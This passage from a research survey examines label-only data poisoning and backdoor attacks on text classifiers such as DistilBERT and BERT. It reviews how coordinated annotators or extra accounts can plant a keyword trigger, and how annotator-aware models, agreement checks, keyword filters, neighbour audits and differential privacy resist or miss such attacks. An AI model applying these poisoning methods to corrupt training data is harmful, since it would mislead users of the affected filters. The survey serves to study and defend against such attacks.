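One result seems to contradict the importance of honest labels, and it is the best reason not to assume that an honest majority always protects a model. Xu and colleagues repeated their attack on CIFAR-10 with an attacker who could see and relabel only a tenth of the training pictures. If that tenth was a random sample, honest labels outnumbered false ones by about nine to one among pictures with the feature. The attack still succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 20.4% for FLIP under the same restriction.

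The test method probably explains this result. The generator rewrites every test picture and may make the feature much stronger than in natural pictures, so that even a weak association changes the prediction. Forum users don't exaggerate the word "god" in this way. The attacker also searched for the feature that a network could learn most easily, while a political group has to use the words its opponents use. A test on unaltered pictures with the feature would show whether this explanation is right.

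A keyword is spelled the same way in new inputs as in the training texts, but its context varies. "God" appears in prayers, jokes, insults and expressions of relief, and the surrounding words provide evidence that competes with the trigger. A name is more uniform, but people shorten it. The test sentences in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* all contained the full film title, so we can't infer from the 100% success rate how the model would treat a review of "the new Bond".

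A rare name thus satisfies the premise about honest labels and usually the one about form. But a label-only attacker needs existing texts to mislabel, and a rare name appears in few of them. The attacker in the "James Bond" experiment could write 50 sentences about a film that no review in the data mentioned, whereas an annotator would have had nothing to label. The best target for annotators is a name that appears in a few dozen training texts and becomes common later, such as that of a local politician who runs for national office. They would also need to find those texts, which is easy if they can search the data but nearly impossible if texts are assigned at random.

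### Comparing the results

Attack success rates cannot be compared with the loss of R² that Ferdinan and Kocoń report, because either measure can change without the other. False labels can lower R² without changing any decision, and an inserted trigger such as "cf" can succeed every time while R² on ordinary texts barely changes.

The papers also measured success rates differently. Jha and colleagues counted only trucks, Chen and colleagues left out pictures that a clean model misclassified, and BITE's test texts can contain several triggers at once. The most useful comparison in the table below is between the two columns of percentages. In the label-only rows with a success rate, either the attacker controlled all the labels on trigger examples or the training data contained no such examples.

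| Experiment | Attacker's powers | Corrupted share of the dataset | Corrupted share of trigger examples | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, MS-COCO | Changes labels on every picture with the trigger | 1.5% | 100% | Attack success rate | 89.1% and 96.1% |
| Jha and colleagues, CIFAR-10, wave pattern | Changes calculated labels; knows the data; alters test pictures | 2% | No trigger in the training data | Attack success rate | 99.4% |
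| *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, CIFAR-10 | Changes labels on every picture with the feature | 5% | 100% | Attack success rate, unaltered pictures | 89.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, six datasets | Changes labels; searches for the best trigger; rewrites test pictures | 0.5% | 100% | Attack success rate | 92.1% on average |
| Gupta and Krishna, SST-2 | Changes texts and labels; alters test texts | Under 0.5% | Close to 100% | Attack success rate | 100% |
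| Gupta and Krishna, SST-2, correct labels | Changes texts only; alters test texts | About 5% | No false labels | Attack success rate | About 100% |
| *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, film title in the added texts | Adds texts with false labels | 0.07% | 100% | Attack success rate | 100% |
| Yan and colleagues, emotion tweets | Changes texts only; knows the data; rewrites test texts | 1% | No false labels | Attack success rate | 47.6% |
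| Ferdinan and Kocoń, first experiment | Changes labels for half of the annotators, with a compromise probability of 0.5 | About 25% | About 25% | R² for honest users | Fell from 24.9% to 13.6% |

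## Models that take account of who gave each label

In the worked example with a corrupted share of 25%, the best single prediction for "god" posts rises from 0.3 to 0.475 because it has to fit both honest and malicious annotators. A model that also receives the annotator's identity can make a separate prediction for each person. Squared error is lowest when each prediction matches that person's own labels, so the model predicts about 0.3 for a typical honest volunteer and 1 for a malicious one. If the forum gives everyone a personal filter, the malicious volunteers hide "god" posts only from themselves, and the forum doesn't need to know which volunteers are malicious.

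These models work only if they let an annotator's identity change the effect of particular words. Suppose a model instead adds the same adjustment to all of an annotator's scores, half the posts contain a keyword, and honest annotators call 30% of all posts negative. Malicious annotators label posts without the keyword honestly, so raising the model's scores for them on every post improves the fit on trigger posts and worsens it on the others. The best compromise gives honest annotators a score of 0.39 on trigger posts and 0.21 on the others, when both should be 0.3. The adjustment halves the error on trigger posts to 0.09 but creates an error of the same size on the others.

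### Two ways to add the annotator

Ferdinan and Kocoń tested two personalised models. The simpler one, *User-ID*, gives each annotator a token, an artificial word added to every text that person labelled. Like a real word, the token has its own list of numbers, which training adjusts. DistilBERT combines the token with the text, so the model can learn that "god" goes with Negative for one annotator but not for another. To predict how volunteer 17 would label a new post, the software adds volunteer 17's token to it.

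*HuBi-Medium*, whose name is short for "human bias", adapts a method that recommender systems use to predict which films or products a person will like. It keeps the person and the text apart until a late stage, then multiplies them:

y(t, u) = W_TU (a(W_T x_t) ⊗ a(W_U x_u)) + Σ_{word ∈ t} b_word

- y(t, u) is the prediction for text t and user u, with one number for each of the four sentiments.
- x_t is the text embedding, DistilBERT's list of numbers for the text.
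- x_u is the user embedding, a list of 82 numbers that starts out random and that training adjusts for each user.
- W_T and W_U are tables of learned weights that convert the two embeddings into lists of equal length.
- a is the activation function, here softplus, a(z) = ln(1 + e^z), which turns every entry into a positive number.
- ⊗ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.
- W_TU is a third table of learned weights, which converts the products into scores for the sentiments.
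- b_word is a learned bias for one word, the same for all users, and Σ adds up the biases of all the words in the text.

The multiplication lets the model treat the same word differently for different people. Suppose one entry of the converted text list is 2 for posts about god and close to 0 for other posts, and the matching user entry is 1.5 for malicious volunteers and close to 0 for honest ones. The product is 3 when a malicious volunteer labels a post about god and close to 0 otherwise. If W_TU multiplies this product by 0.2 for Negative, the Negative score rises by 0.6 in the first case and hardly changes in the others.

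### Results in the first experiment

Ferdinan and Kocoń tested only User-ID in the first experiment.

| Compromise probability | Baseline R² | User-ID R² | User-ID's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.87% | 28.22% | 3.35 points |
| 0.375 | 19.68% | 27.50% | 7.82 points |
| 0.5 | 13.56% | 26.73% | 13.17 points |

User-ID lost 1.5 points under the strongest attack, while the baseline lost 11.3. User-ID's lead was significant across the compromise probabilities. It was already ahead on clean labels, because knowing the annotator also helps to predict honest disagreement, so only about 10 points of its 13-point lead under the strongest attack reflect resistance to the attack.

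The loss is small enough that chance could account for much of it. Ferdinan and Kocoń report that User-ID's score changed by 0.35 to 0.93 points with each increase in compromise probability, but the net fall over the first three increases was only 0.72 points. Three falls of at least 0.35 points would total at least 1.05, so the score must have risen at least once as the attack got stronger.

This experiment was also an easy test of personalisation. Every text contained a keyword, so the malicious annotators favoured Negative throughout the dataset. A model could have accounted for their false labels with a personal adjustment that ignored the words. User-ID may have learned only that certain annotators often choose Negative.

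### Results in the second experiment

In the second experiment, half the texts had no keyword, and malicious annotators labelled those honestly. A model therefore had to connect particular annotators with particular words, and personalisation helped much less consistently.

Both personalised models did slightly better than the baseline at a malicious-annotator ratio of 30%, but the difference became significant only at 40%. At 50%, only HuBi-Medium was still significantly better than the baseline, and it was also significantly better than User-ID.

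User-ID's lead at 40% came from Negative, Neutral and Ambiguous. It did worse than both other models on Positive. Ferdinan and Kocoń suggest that people mostly agree about what is positive, so a prediction based on everyone's labels is often more accurate than one made for an individual. HuBi-Medium roughly matched the baseline on Positive up to 30% and beat it after that. Ferdinan and Kocoń attribute this to its word biases, since individual words account for much of the agreement.

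They attribute User-ID's failure at 50% to the small number of annotators per text. When few people label each text, User-ID relies more on the text than on the annotator's token, and many false labels then distort how the model represents the text. A simple calculation supports this. If each trigger text has three training annotations and half of all annotations on such texts are false, one text in eight has only false labels, which the model can predict from the wording alone. With five annotations, one text in 32 has only false labels.

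Ferdinan and Kocoń think the remedy is to have more people label each text, but they couldn't test this because no text in GoEmotions has more than five annotators. They could instead have deleted annotations and checked whether User-ID then fails at a lower ratio of malicious annotators.

HuBi-Medium was the most stable model, but the attack still harmed it. Its average R² fell by about 1.05 points for each additional 10% of malicious annotators up to 30%, then by a further 2.4 and 3.12 points. If the first figure applies to all three steps from 0 to 30%, the total loss is about 8.7 points.

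HuBi-Medium's loss is large for a model that is supposed to contain the attack. Assuming that honest annotators give each sentiment to 30% of texts, the squared-error calculation implies that a model without annotator identities should lose about 11 points at the 50% level if it learns the keywords and about 6 if it doesn't. HuBi-Medium's loss falls between the two. It may therefore beat the baseline less because it attributes false labels to the right people than because it avoids whatever made the baseline do so much worse than the calculation predicts. The comparison is rough, because the 30% is an assumption and an attack by half the annotators also leaves fewer honest labels to learn from.

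A researcher could test attribution directly, with little compute, by running each test text through the poisoned model twice, once with an honest annotator's identity and once with a malicious one's. If the model has correctly attributed the false labels to the malicious annotators, the Negative score should be much higher with the malicious identity on trigger texts, and about the same with either identity on other texts. Ferdinan and Kocoń say that harmful predictions are more likely for malicious annotators, but they scored predictions only for honest ones.

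### The claim in the abstract

According to the paper's abstract, the personalised model "outperforms the baseline consistently at any malicious annotation level". This held for User-ID in the first experiment, where the corrupted share reached about 25%, but not in the second, where the baseline was nominally ahead at two levels and neither personalised model had a significant lead until 40%. The introduction adds that the advantage grows with the number of attackers, but User-ID's result at 50% contradicts this. The paper's conclusion is more cautious, limiting the consistent advantage to attackers who don't always label maliciously and saying that the models need testing on other datasets and tasks and against more sophisticated attacks.

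Ferdinan and Kocoń have since published a journal article on the subject, *Fortifying NLP models against poisoning attacks: The power of personalized prediction architectures* (2025), which the computer science bibliography dblp lists under *Information Fusion*. The subtitle suggests that they still see personalisation as a defence. The figures above all come from the 2023 paper, so anyone deciding whether to rely on them should also consult the article.

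The evidence for personalisation is broader when labels are honest. *Human-centered neural reasoning for subjective content processing* (2023) compared five HuBi models with models that give everyone the same prediction, on 14 tasks involving offensive, emotional and humorous texts. The HuBi models did far better on all of them. *Personalized Large Language Models* (Wozniak, Koptyra and colleagues, 2024) found consistent gains from fine-tuning several large language models with information about the annotator. A forum might therefore choose a personalised model even if it expected no attack. But a model that predicts honest differences of opinion well may still be vulnerable to people who coordinate their labels.

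### Users without a history

Most forum readers never label anything, and a personalised model has nothing to learn about them. A simplified model shows what this means for the attack. Suppose training fits a crowd average for "god" posts plus a personal difference for each user, and penalises large differences. The prediction for a user who has labelled n "god" posts is then

(n × the user's own average + k × the crowd average) / (n + k),

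where k sets the strength of the penalty. Take k = 5 and the poisoned crowd average of 0.475. An honest user who calls 30% of "god" posts negative gets a score of about 0.39 after labelling five of them and 0.34 after twenty. With no labels at all, the score is 0.475, the same as from the baseline. User-ID and HuBi-Medium don't use this formula, but they too can learn about a user only from that user's labels.

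An obvious solution is to ask newcomers for a few labels. Kocoń and Baran (2023) write that, for subjective tasks, the most important information about a person is how they labelled at least a few example texts. Random examples would be inefficient on the forum because only one post in fifty mentions god. In *PALS*, Kanclerz, Karanowski and colleagues (2023) propose choosing the texts each person labels so that the model learns their preferences with less effort. Kanclerz's doctoral thesis reports that such methods help most when labelled data are scarce. They might also help against this attack, since false labels create disagreement about "god" posts, and a method that looks for texts on which people disagree would tend to select those posts.

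Ferdinan and Kocoń assumed that the training data included several texts labelled by each user they tested, so they didn't test users without a history. Annotators in the second experiment supplied 444 annotations each on average, so the 15% of texts that stand for a new user's first annotations would provide about 67 per user. Few forum readers would label that many texts before their filter started to protect them.

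The software also has to identify the reader. Visitors who aren't logged in would need a default prediction, and a default based on the whole crowd's labels would include the poisoned ones. For logged-in users, the forum has to store a profile of what each person finds negative, which is sensitive information on subjects such as religion. *Privacy-Preserving Personal Model Training* (2017) describes a system that avoids storing users' data centrally by training a personal model on each user's own device. An attacker would need access to the device to poison the personal model. But the system also uses a shared model trained on data from volunteers, and malicious volunteers can corrupt that model.

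### Part-time attackers and extra accounts

Attackers gain little by labelling honestly some of the time, because the model doesn't have to classify people as malicious or honest. If someone corrupts half their annotations, about half of the model's predictions for that person will be corrupted. The first experiment tested this mixed labelling, and User-ID performed well.

Opening more accounts is a bigger threat. In the simplified model, an account that has labelled n "god" posts counts towards the crowd average with weight n/(n + k). Suppose 30 honest volunteers and 10 malicious accounts label 15 "god" posts each. The crowd average is 0.475, as before. If the attackers spread the same 150 false labels over 150 accounts, the average rises to 0.67. With only one label from each of these accounts, the model can attribute less of the negativity to personal habit, so it attributes more to the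 word. The score for an honest volunteer with 15 labels rises only from 0.34 to 0.39, but a newcomer's score, which equals the crowd average, rises from 0.475 to 0.67.

If the forum knew that "god" was the keyword, it could ignore accounts with fewer than, say, 15 labels on "god" posts. A minimum number of labels on posts of any kind is more practical and would at least force the attackers to do some work for each extra account. Ferdinan and Kocoń's experiments don't cover attackers who add accounts, since the set of 82 annotators is fixed.

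Recommender systems also make separate predictions for each person, yet attackers use fake profiles to promote chosen items to chosen users, as Ferdinan and Kocoń describe. Personalised models rely partly on similarities between users. A malicious annotator who mislabels only posts containing a keyword such as "god" may look much like an honest one. The model could then extend the false labels to honest users who have labelled few posts containing that keyword.

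### When everyone needs the same answer

A personal filter limits the attack because each person's labels mainly affect what that person sees. But many moderation systems have to decide whether a post stays up for everybody, so they must combine a personalised model's predictions for different annotators. In the worked example, averaging the predictions over all annotators gives 0.475, the same score as the poisoned baseline.

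Counting each annotator's predicted decision as one vote doesn't solve the problem either, because the attackers' predicted votes are counted too. If 40% of honest annotators would hide a post, and a quarter of all annotators are malicious and would all hide it, 55% of the predicted votes are for hiding it.

Personalisation helps here only if the forum chooses whose predicted labels to count. It could, for example, predict how a few trusted moderators would label each post and ignore the predictions for everyone else. The moderators would have to label enough posts for the model to learn their views, but not every post. Ferdinan and Kocoń tested predictions for known honest users, which offers some support for this approach, but they did not test any decision that combined those predictions. The forum could also try to identify and remove suspicious annotators, which is a separate problem.

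The law also sometimes requires one answer for all users. *Personalization up to a Point* (2025) found that fully personalised hate speech detectors served users better overall but made predictions that violated legal limits, especially for users who tolerate very hateful content. It adds a second classifier that marks the legal boundary and overrides the personalised prediction. This greatly reduced the violations and served users almost as well. A forum under attack would need to train the second classifier on labels from people it trusts, because if it used the volunteers' labels, malicious annotators could again influence what everyone sees.

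### The word bias that all users share

HuBi-Medium adds the same bias for "god" to every user's prediction, and false labels can raise that bias. Ferdinan and Kocoń regard the word biases as part of the defence because they help prevent dramatic changes in how the model represents texts when some labels are malicious. If the bias absorbs the planted association, the rest of the model changes less, but the Negative score for "god" posts also rises for honest users.

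The user-specific part of the formula could cancel this rise. If the bias for "god" ends up 0.175 too high, the multiplied term has to subtract 0.175 for honest users and add another 0.525 for malicious ones. The formula allows this because the weights in W_TU can be negative. But the model has to learn the correction from each honest user's labels, so the correction would be least reliable for users who have labelled few "god" posts. HuBi-Medium's loss of nearly nine points is compatible with an incomplete correction.

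User-ID has no separate word biases, but all its users share the representation of "god" and the layers that process it, so false labels can affect them in the same way. HuBi-Medium stores part of the association in its word biases, which a researcher can inspect. Comparing the biases of the fifteen keywords in a clean and a poisoned model would show how much the attack changed them. Resetting those biases to their clean values and measuring R² for honest users again would show how much harm the changes did. Ferdinan and Kocoń do not report either measurement or results for a version of HuBi-Medium without word biases.

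## Telling malicious labels from honest ones

Before the forum can exclude malicious annotators, it has to decide what makes an annotator malicious. Ferdinan and Kocoń define malicious users as those who want to change or damage the model and don't base their labels on any personal value or moral justification. They warn that malicious and subjective labels can both look like statistical outliers.

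### Four people who give the same label

Suppose four volunteers mark "thank god, the surgery went well" as negative.

- The saboteur can see that the post is harmless but wants the filter to hide it.
- The dissenter sincerely finds all religious talk unpleasant.
- The careless worker clicks "negative" on every post without reading it, to finish sooner.
- The campaigner has heard from the group that posts mentioning god are covert preaching, believes it, and marks them for that reason.

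Of the three annotators, only the saboteur is malicious. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) points out that annotators' beliefs and identities can shape what they consider offensive in subjective tasks, so the dissenter's label is the kind of information the forum asked for. The careless worker meets only half of the definition, because the label doesn't reflect the worker's judgement but isn't meant to change the model either.

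The campaigner is harder to classify. People in the politically or ideologically motivated groups that Ferdinan and Kocoń mention do act on a personal value, so the definition, read literally, would excuse them. It makes more sense if the value has to concern the text itself. Someone who dislikes preaching and believes the surgery post is preaching is reporting a judgement, even if the belief is false and came from the group, but someone who thinks the post is fine and marks it because they want a forum without religion is using the label to change the forum.

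One way to tell malicious labels from honest ones is to ask whether the annotator would give the same label if nobody were going to train a model on it. Someone trying to sabotage the model would not, but someone who disagrees with the usual label or sincerely campaigns for a view would. So would a careless worker who only wants to finish.

All four people gave this post the same label, so the forum can't tell them apart using only the post and its label. Their labels on other posts can identify the careless worker, who also marks football posts as negative, but the other three may agree with everyone else about football. Eisenstein's substitution test doesn't separate those three either, because a person who dislikes religious talk may honestly mark "thank god" as negative and "thank goodness" as positive. Labels can therefore show that someone reacts to a word, and that several accounts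 react to the same word, but not why.

The forum could ask annotators why they disagree. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators classified their own disagreements as errors, differences of interpretation, or different answers that were equally correct. They had originally given identical answers on 34 to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. This procedure works for people who want to explain themselves, but a saboteur can claim that a malicious label is an honest disagreement.

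Stricter instructions would let the forum judge a label without knowing the annotator's motive. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) mentions a distinction between descriptive annotation, which invites people's own views, and prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a rule. If the rule is "mark a post as negative only if it attacks someone", a negative label on the surgery post is wrong whoever gave it. The filter would then apply the forum's rule, but the forum would learn less about which posts its readers dislike.

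### Agreement with the majority

A common check compares each annotator with the others. Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to mark Reddit posts and comments as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. Eight people labelled each text. Small trials had led the researchers to expect about 80% of labels to match the majority, but the first two large batches averaged 74.6% and 71.0%. The researchers then compared each worker's labels with the majority label of the other annotators, and flagged workers who matched it less than 25% of the time as malicious. After other people redid the flagged workers' labels, agreement rose to 87% and 91%.

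Some of that rise was inevitable, because replacing the workers who most disagree with the majority raises agreement even if the majority is wrong. The flagged workers were also careless, not malicious in Ferdinan and Kocoń's sense. On inspection, Rizoiu and colleagues found a few prolific workers who hadn't read the texts and answered randomly or by a fixed strategy to save effort.

The minimum of 25% agreement with the majority doesn't catch everyone who answers without reading the texts. Someone who picks one of the three answers at random matches the majority about a third of the time. Someone who always answers "neither" is even less likely to be caught, since 77.9% of the texts in the final dataset carry that label. A worker who always chose "anti-Brexit" would match only about 18% of the time and be caught. For later batches, the researchers admitted only workers with at least 20 earlier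 annotations and 50% agreement, which would exclude workers who answer at random but not those who always answer "neither".

This check is even less likely to catch a keyword attacker. Suppose a malicious volunteer labels 1,000 of the forum's posts, 20 of which contain "god". Honest volunteers match the majority 80% of the time, and the majority labels 30% of "god" posts negative.

- On the 980 other posts, the malicious volunteer labels honestly and matches the majority 784 times.
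- On the 20 "god" posts, the volunteer always answers "negative" and matches it 6 times.

The total is 790 matches, or 79.0%. An honest volunteer's score would vary by more than one percentage point by chance. Even an attacker who used all fifteen GoEmotions keywords, which account for 8.7% of the annotations, would score about 76%. The attacker's score would fall below 50% only if the keywords occurred in more than 60% of the posts.

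The forum could instead calculate agreement separately for each word. On posts containing "god", the malicious volunteer matches the majority 30% of the time and an honest one 80%. An honest volunteer would match it on six or fewer of 20 posts only about twice in a million cases. If the forum flagged every result that low while testing 82 annotators on 500 frequent words, with 20 posts for each combination, it would expect fewer than 0.1 false alarms and would catch about 60% of annotators who label every post containing a particular word "negative". This calculation assumes that honest people agree equally often about every topic. The honest dissenter violates that assumption and would trigger the alarm as the malicious volunteer does.

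### What spam filters remove

Low agreement is normal in subjective tasks. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement between two annotators and p_e is the agreement they would reach by chance. *Beyond Majority Voting* gives a kappa of 27% for GoEmotions, which counts as low. A filter that removes people who disagree would have many honest candidates to choose from.

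Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how often such filters remove the wrong people. They needed datasets that had kept known spammers' answers, and only two of the 22 they considered were usable. In DICES-350, a dataset on harmful language, 123 people had each rated the same 350 items on a three-point scale, and 19 were spammers. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers had answered 16 questions about their work on a seven-point scale, and 40 were spammers. The datasets' creators had identified the spammers with manual checks, attention tests and other data, so some people may be misclassified.

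The researchers ranked the annotators with three methods and removed progressively more of the lowest-ranked. One method averages an annotator's kappa with each of the others. CrowdTruth also scores annotators by agreement, but disagreement lowers the score less on ambiguous items. MACE assumes that each item has one true answer and estimates the probability θ that an annotator gives it. It models the rest of the annotator's answers as spam, picked according to a personal habit.

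None of the methods did well. On the survey, they never classified annotators more accurately than a rule that removes nobody, which is right about 81% of the time because 167 of the 207 people are genuine. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE beat that rule only while they removed fewer than 10% of the annotators, and they were most accurate at 2 to 4%, or about two to five people. CrowdTruth soon did worse than the rule. Once they removed more than about 5% of the annotators, all three methods moved the average label further from the genuine annotators' average. They also tended to reduce the variety of answers, CrowdTruth most of all.

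To find out why, Fleisig and colleagues replaced the real spammers with simulated ones. All three methods detected spammers who answered at random. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed. MACE found them all on DICES-350 but failed on the survey. The real spammers were more like this second kind. Most answered much like everyone else, and the few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Their answers were less random than those of honest people, whose opinions varied from item to item.

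A malicious annotator who targets one word is hard to detect, like the spammers whose labels resemble everyone else's. Fleisig and colleagues didn't test such annotators, but MACE would be unlikely to estimate a low θ for someone who answers honestly on 98% of posts. They recommend adding other evidence, such as the time spent on each item or answers to test questions with known labels. Ordinary test questions would miss this attack, since the malicious annotator answers them correctly unless they contain the keyword. The forum would need harmless test posts with many different common words, including "god".

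In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to protect honest minorities. Their model resembles MACE but allows each group of annotators, such as an age group, to have its own true answer to each item. Someone who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group keeps a good reliability score. In simulations with 150 annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority, the correlation between annotators' estimated and actual reliability was 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The model also recovered the minority's opinions much better than methods that assume a single truth.

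To use NUTMEG, the builder must know which group each volunteer belongs to. If the forum asks them in a questionnaire, malicious volunteers can lie on it or come from several groups. Ivey and colleagues suggest that the builder could also infer groups from labelling behaviour. But people who all mark "god" posts as negative might then end up in a group of their own, and the model would preserve their false labels as that group's sincere opinion.

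### Searching for suspicious words

A builder can look for the trigger instead of scoring people. Chuanshuai Chen and Jiazhu Dai, who had devised the attack with the sentence about the 3D movie, also developed a defence against it in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020). The defence uses an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, the hidden state h, after each word.

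1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Score every word in every training text by its effect on the model. One part of the score is the largest change that the word causes in any entry of the hidden state, ‖h_i − h_{i−1}‖_∞. The other part measures how the final hidden state changes when the text is modified.
3. Keep the highest-scoring words of each text as its keywords, and record how often each keyword occurs with each label and how high it scores on average.
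4. Pick the word that best fits the pattern of a trigger, which is frequent, tied to one label and high-scoring almost everywhere.
5. Delete the texts that have this word among their keywords, and train a new model on the rest.

Chen and Dai's method removed at least 91% of the poisoned texts on four datasets. It doesn't need any trusted data, but it assumes a single backdoor and a trigger sentence strong enough to determine the prediction almost by itself. Even on a clean dataset, it may flag an innocent word and delete some normal texts, though Chen and Dai found that this did little harm.

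In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) filter out poisoned examples without using a model. They compute a z-score for the association between each word and each label, list the pairs with extreme scores, using a cut-off of 18 standard deviations, and delete the training examples that contain a listed word and carry its label. When an attacker inserted rare strings such as "cf" and "mb" into 20% of the examples in four datasets, this filter found all the poisoned examples and deleted at most 3.6% of the clean ones.

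The filter deleted more clean examples when the trigger was made of common words. On film reviews with the trigger "I watched this movie", it found every poisoned example but also deleted 24.6% of the clean ones, probably because honest reviewers use the same words. It deleted between 0.3% and 5.5% of the clean examples in the other three datasets, where the trigger was "no cross, no crown".

He and colleagues also inserted high-frequency words as triggers, and the filter lowered attack success on film reviews from 99.1% to 9.2%. This doesn't show that the filter works on common trigger words in general, because the attacker added the words to a fifth of the examples and gave all of those the target label. On film reviews, that means about 13,500 false examples, which can produce an extreme z-score even for a common word. A volunteer who can only mislabel existing posts can't create that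 many.

On the forum, the filter would miss the corrupted labels and delete honest ones. Suppose the cut-off means a z-score of 18. With 600 annotations and a corrupted share of 25%, "god" has a z-score of only 9.4, and it would need about 2,200 annotations to reach 18. A swear word can exceed 18 before anyone attacks it, so the filter would delete the honest negative labels on posts that contain it. Chen and Dai's method has the same problem, because a swear word is naturally frequent, tied to the negative label and important to the prediction, while "god" appears with mixed labels and has a weaker effect on each post.

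Lowering the cut-off to catch "god" would also delete honest labels. Of the 600 annotations, all 150 from malicious volunteers are negative, as are 135 of the 450 from honest volunteers. The filter would delete all 285, leaving 315 annotations with no negative labels. A model trained on these would learn that posts about god are never negative, and the forum's filter would let through real abuse that mentions god. Deletion does not cause this problem when an inserted trigger never occurs in honest text.

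### Auditing labels in features that never saw them

The methods so far look at people or words. An audit of single labels instead asks whether each label fits the item it belongs to, often by comparison with similar items. Dey and Islam, in their study from October 2026, find the k most similar training pictures for each picture i and calculate the share with a different label:

d(i) = (1/k) Σ 1[y_j ≠ y_i],

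where the sum runs over the k neighbours j and 1[…] equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. They used 20 neighbours.

Similarity depends on the features, which are the numbers that represent each picture. Dey and Islam ran the same check on the same labels with different features. They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The attack was FLIP, which plants a backdoor by changing only labels. In the version meant to make a network classify dogs as cats, 3% of the labels were false.

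The check was hardly better than guessing (AUROC 0.546) when it used features from a network trained on the poisoned labels. The AUROC was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, an image model trained on none of the labels. The likely reason is that training on a false label moves an image's features towards those of other images with that label, until its new neighbours appear to confirm the label. In a control experiment, the same type of network trained on correct labels gave an AUROC of 0.995, so the false labels, rather than the type of network, caused the poor result.

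They then deleted the suspicious pictures, trained a new model on the rest, and measured how often the attack still worked. Better detection didn't always make the new model safer. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had an AUROC of 0.959 on the dog pictures, compared with 0.951 for a method that compares each picture with the average of its class. Both methods deleted 2,728 pictures, but the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the other method.

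AUROC depends on the whole ranking, including tens of thousands of pictures whose labels are obviously fine, but an audit deletes only the examples at the top of the list. Confident Learning found only about half as many of the false labels there. A forum that compares audits should therefore retrain its filter on the data each audit keeps and test each retrained filter on texts that contain the trigger.

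All of these tests used small images from ten classes. A forum could try the same idea on text, finding similar posts with a language model that was not trained on the volunteers' labels. The posts most similar to "thank god, the surgery went well" would probably be other expressions of relief, most of them labelled positive, so a negative label would stand out. That would be useful because false labels on such harmless posts do the most damage.

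However, many forum posts have no correct label, unlike pictures of dogs. One of Dey and Islam's rules deletes a label when more than half of its neighbours differ from it. If honest annotators call 30% of a group of similar posts negative, each negative label differs from about 70% of its neighbours, and the rule deletes it even though nobody attacked. The audit also doesn't consider who gave a label, so a saboteur and an honest dissenter who give a post the same label get the same score. Dog pictures were also familiar material for DINOv2, while a language model may handle a forum's slang or irony less well.

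### Limiting the influence of single examples

A builder can also keep every label and change the training procedure. *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses differential privacy, a method that prevents a trained model from revealing whether a particular example was in its training data. It does this by limiting how much any one example can affect the model, which also limits what a poisoned example can do.

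Each training example produces a gradient g, the direction and size of the change it would make to the model. The method first shortens, or clips, every gradient that is longer than a limit c,

g ← g / max(1, ‖g‖/c),

then adds random noise to the total for each batch. Xu and colleagues expected poisoned examples to lose the most, since a surprising combination of phrase and label produces a large gradient.

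The experiments covered three models on film reviews, questions and encyclopedia entries. The attacker put the phrase "differential privacy" in front of fewer than 0.5% of the training texts and gave those texts the target label. In six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, clipping or noise reduced attack success to below 5% and lowered accuracy by less than 5%. In one of the best cases, attack success fell from 94.9% to 0.8%, and accuracy fell by 0.5%.

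BERT was harder to protect. Clipping and noise together still left attack success at 33.9% on film reviews, 44.5% on encyclopedia entries and 30.8% on questions. Adding noise lowered accuracy on the questions from 92.8% to 87.4%, but clipping alone had left attack success there at 95.1%. Training also took about 2.2 times as long.

The privacy guarantee offers little protection against a keyword attack, because it limits only the effect of single examples. Apart from a small correction, removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For a group of n examples, the limit grows to e^(nε). With ε = 0.1, it is 1.11 for one example and about 3.3 million for the 150 false annotations on "god" posts.

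Clipping might still help, but it would also reduce the influence of honest minorities. If a model gives all "god" posts the same score and clips so strongly that every annotation pushes that score equally hard, the score moves towards whichever side has more annotations instead of settling at their average. With 47.5% recorded negative, the score falls towards 0, and the honest 30% lose their influence along with the attackers. Once the corrupted share passes 29%, negative annotations are in the majority and the score rises towards 1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also limit the influence of some harmless examples.

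### Comparing what the methods assume

| Method | Main assumption | Whom or what it may wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | Bad annotators disagree on many texts | Sincere minorities |
| MACE | Each item has one true answer, and bad annotators often ignore it | People whose opinions differ from the estimated truth |
| NUTMEG | The builder knows the relevant groups, and members of a group agree | People who differ from their own group |
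| Backdoor Keyword Identification | One inserted trigger dominates the prediction | Texts with naturally strong words, such as swear words |
| Word-label z-scores | The trigger is tied to its label far more closely than ordinary words are | Honest negative labels on posts with negative words |
| Neighbour audit with independent features | Similar items deserve the same label | Minority opinions, and posts whose meaning differs from similar-looking ones |
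| Differentially private training | There are few poisoned examples, and each has an unusually large effect | Nobody entirely, but rare opinions and unusual uses of words count for less |

An attacker who knows which check the builder uses can often adapt the false labels to pass it. None of the experiments included volunteers who mislabel only posts containing an ordinary word, so these results don't show how well any of the methods would handle such volunteers, even ones who don't know which check is used.

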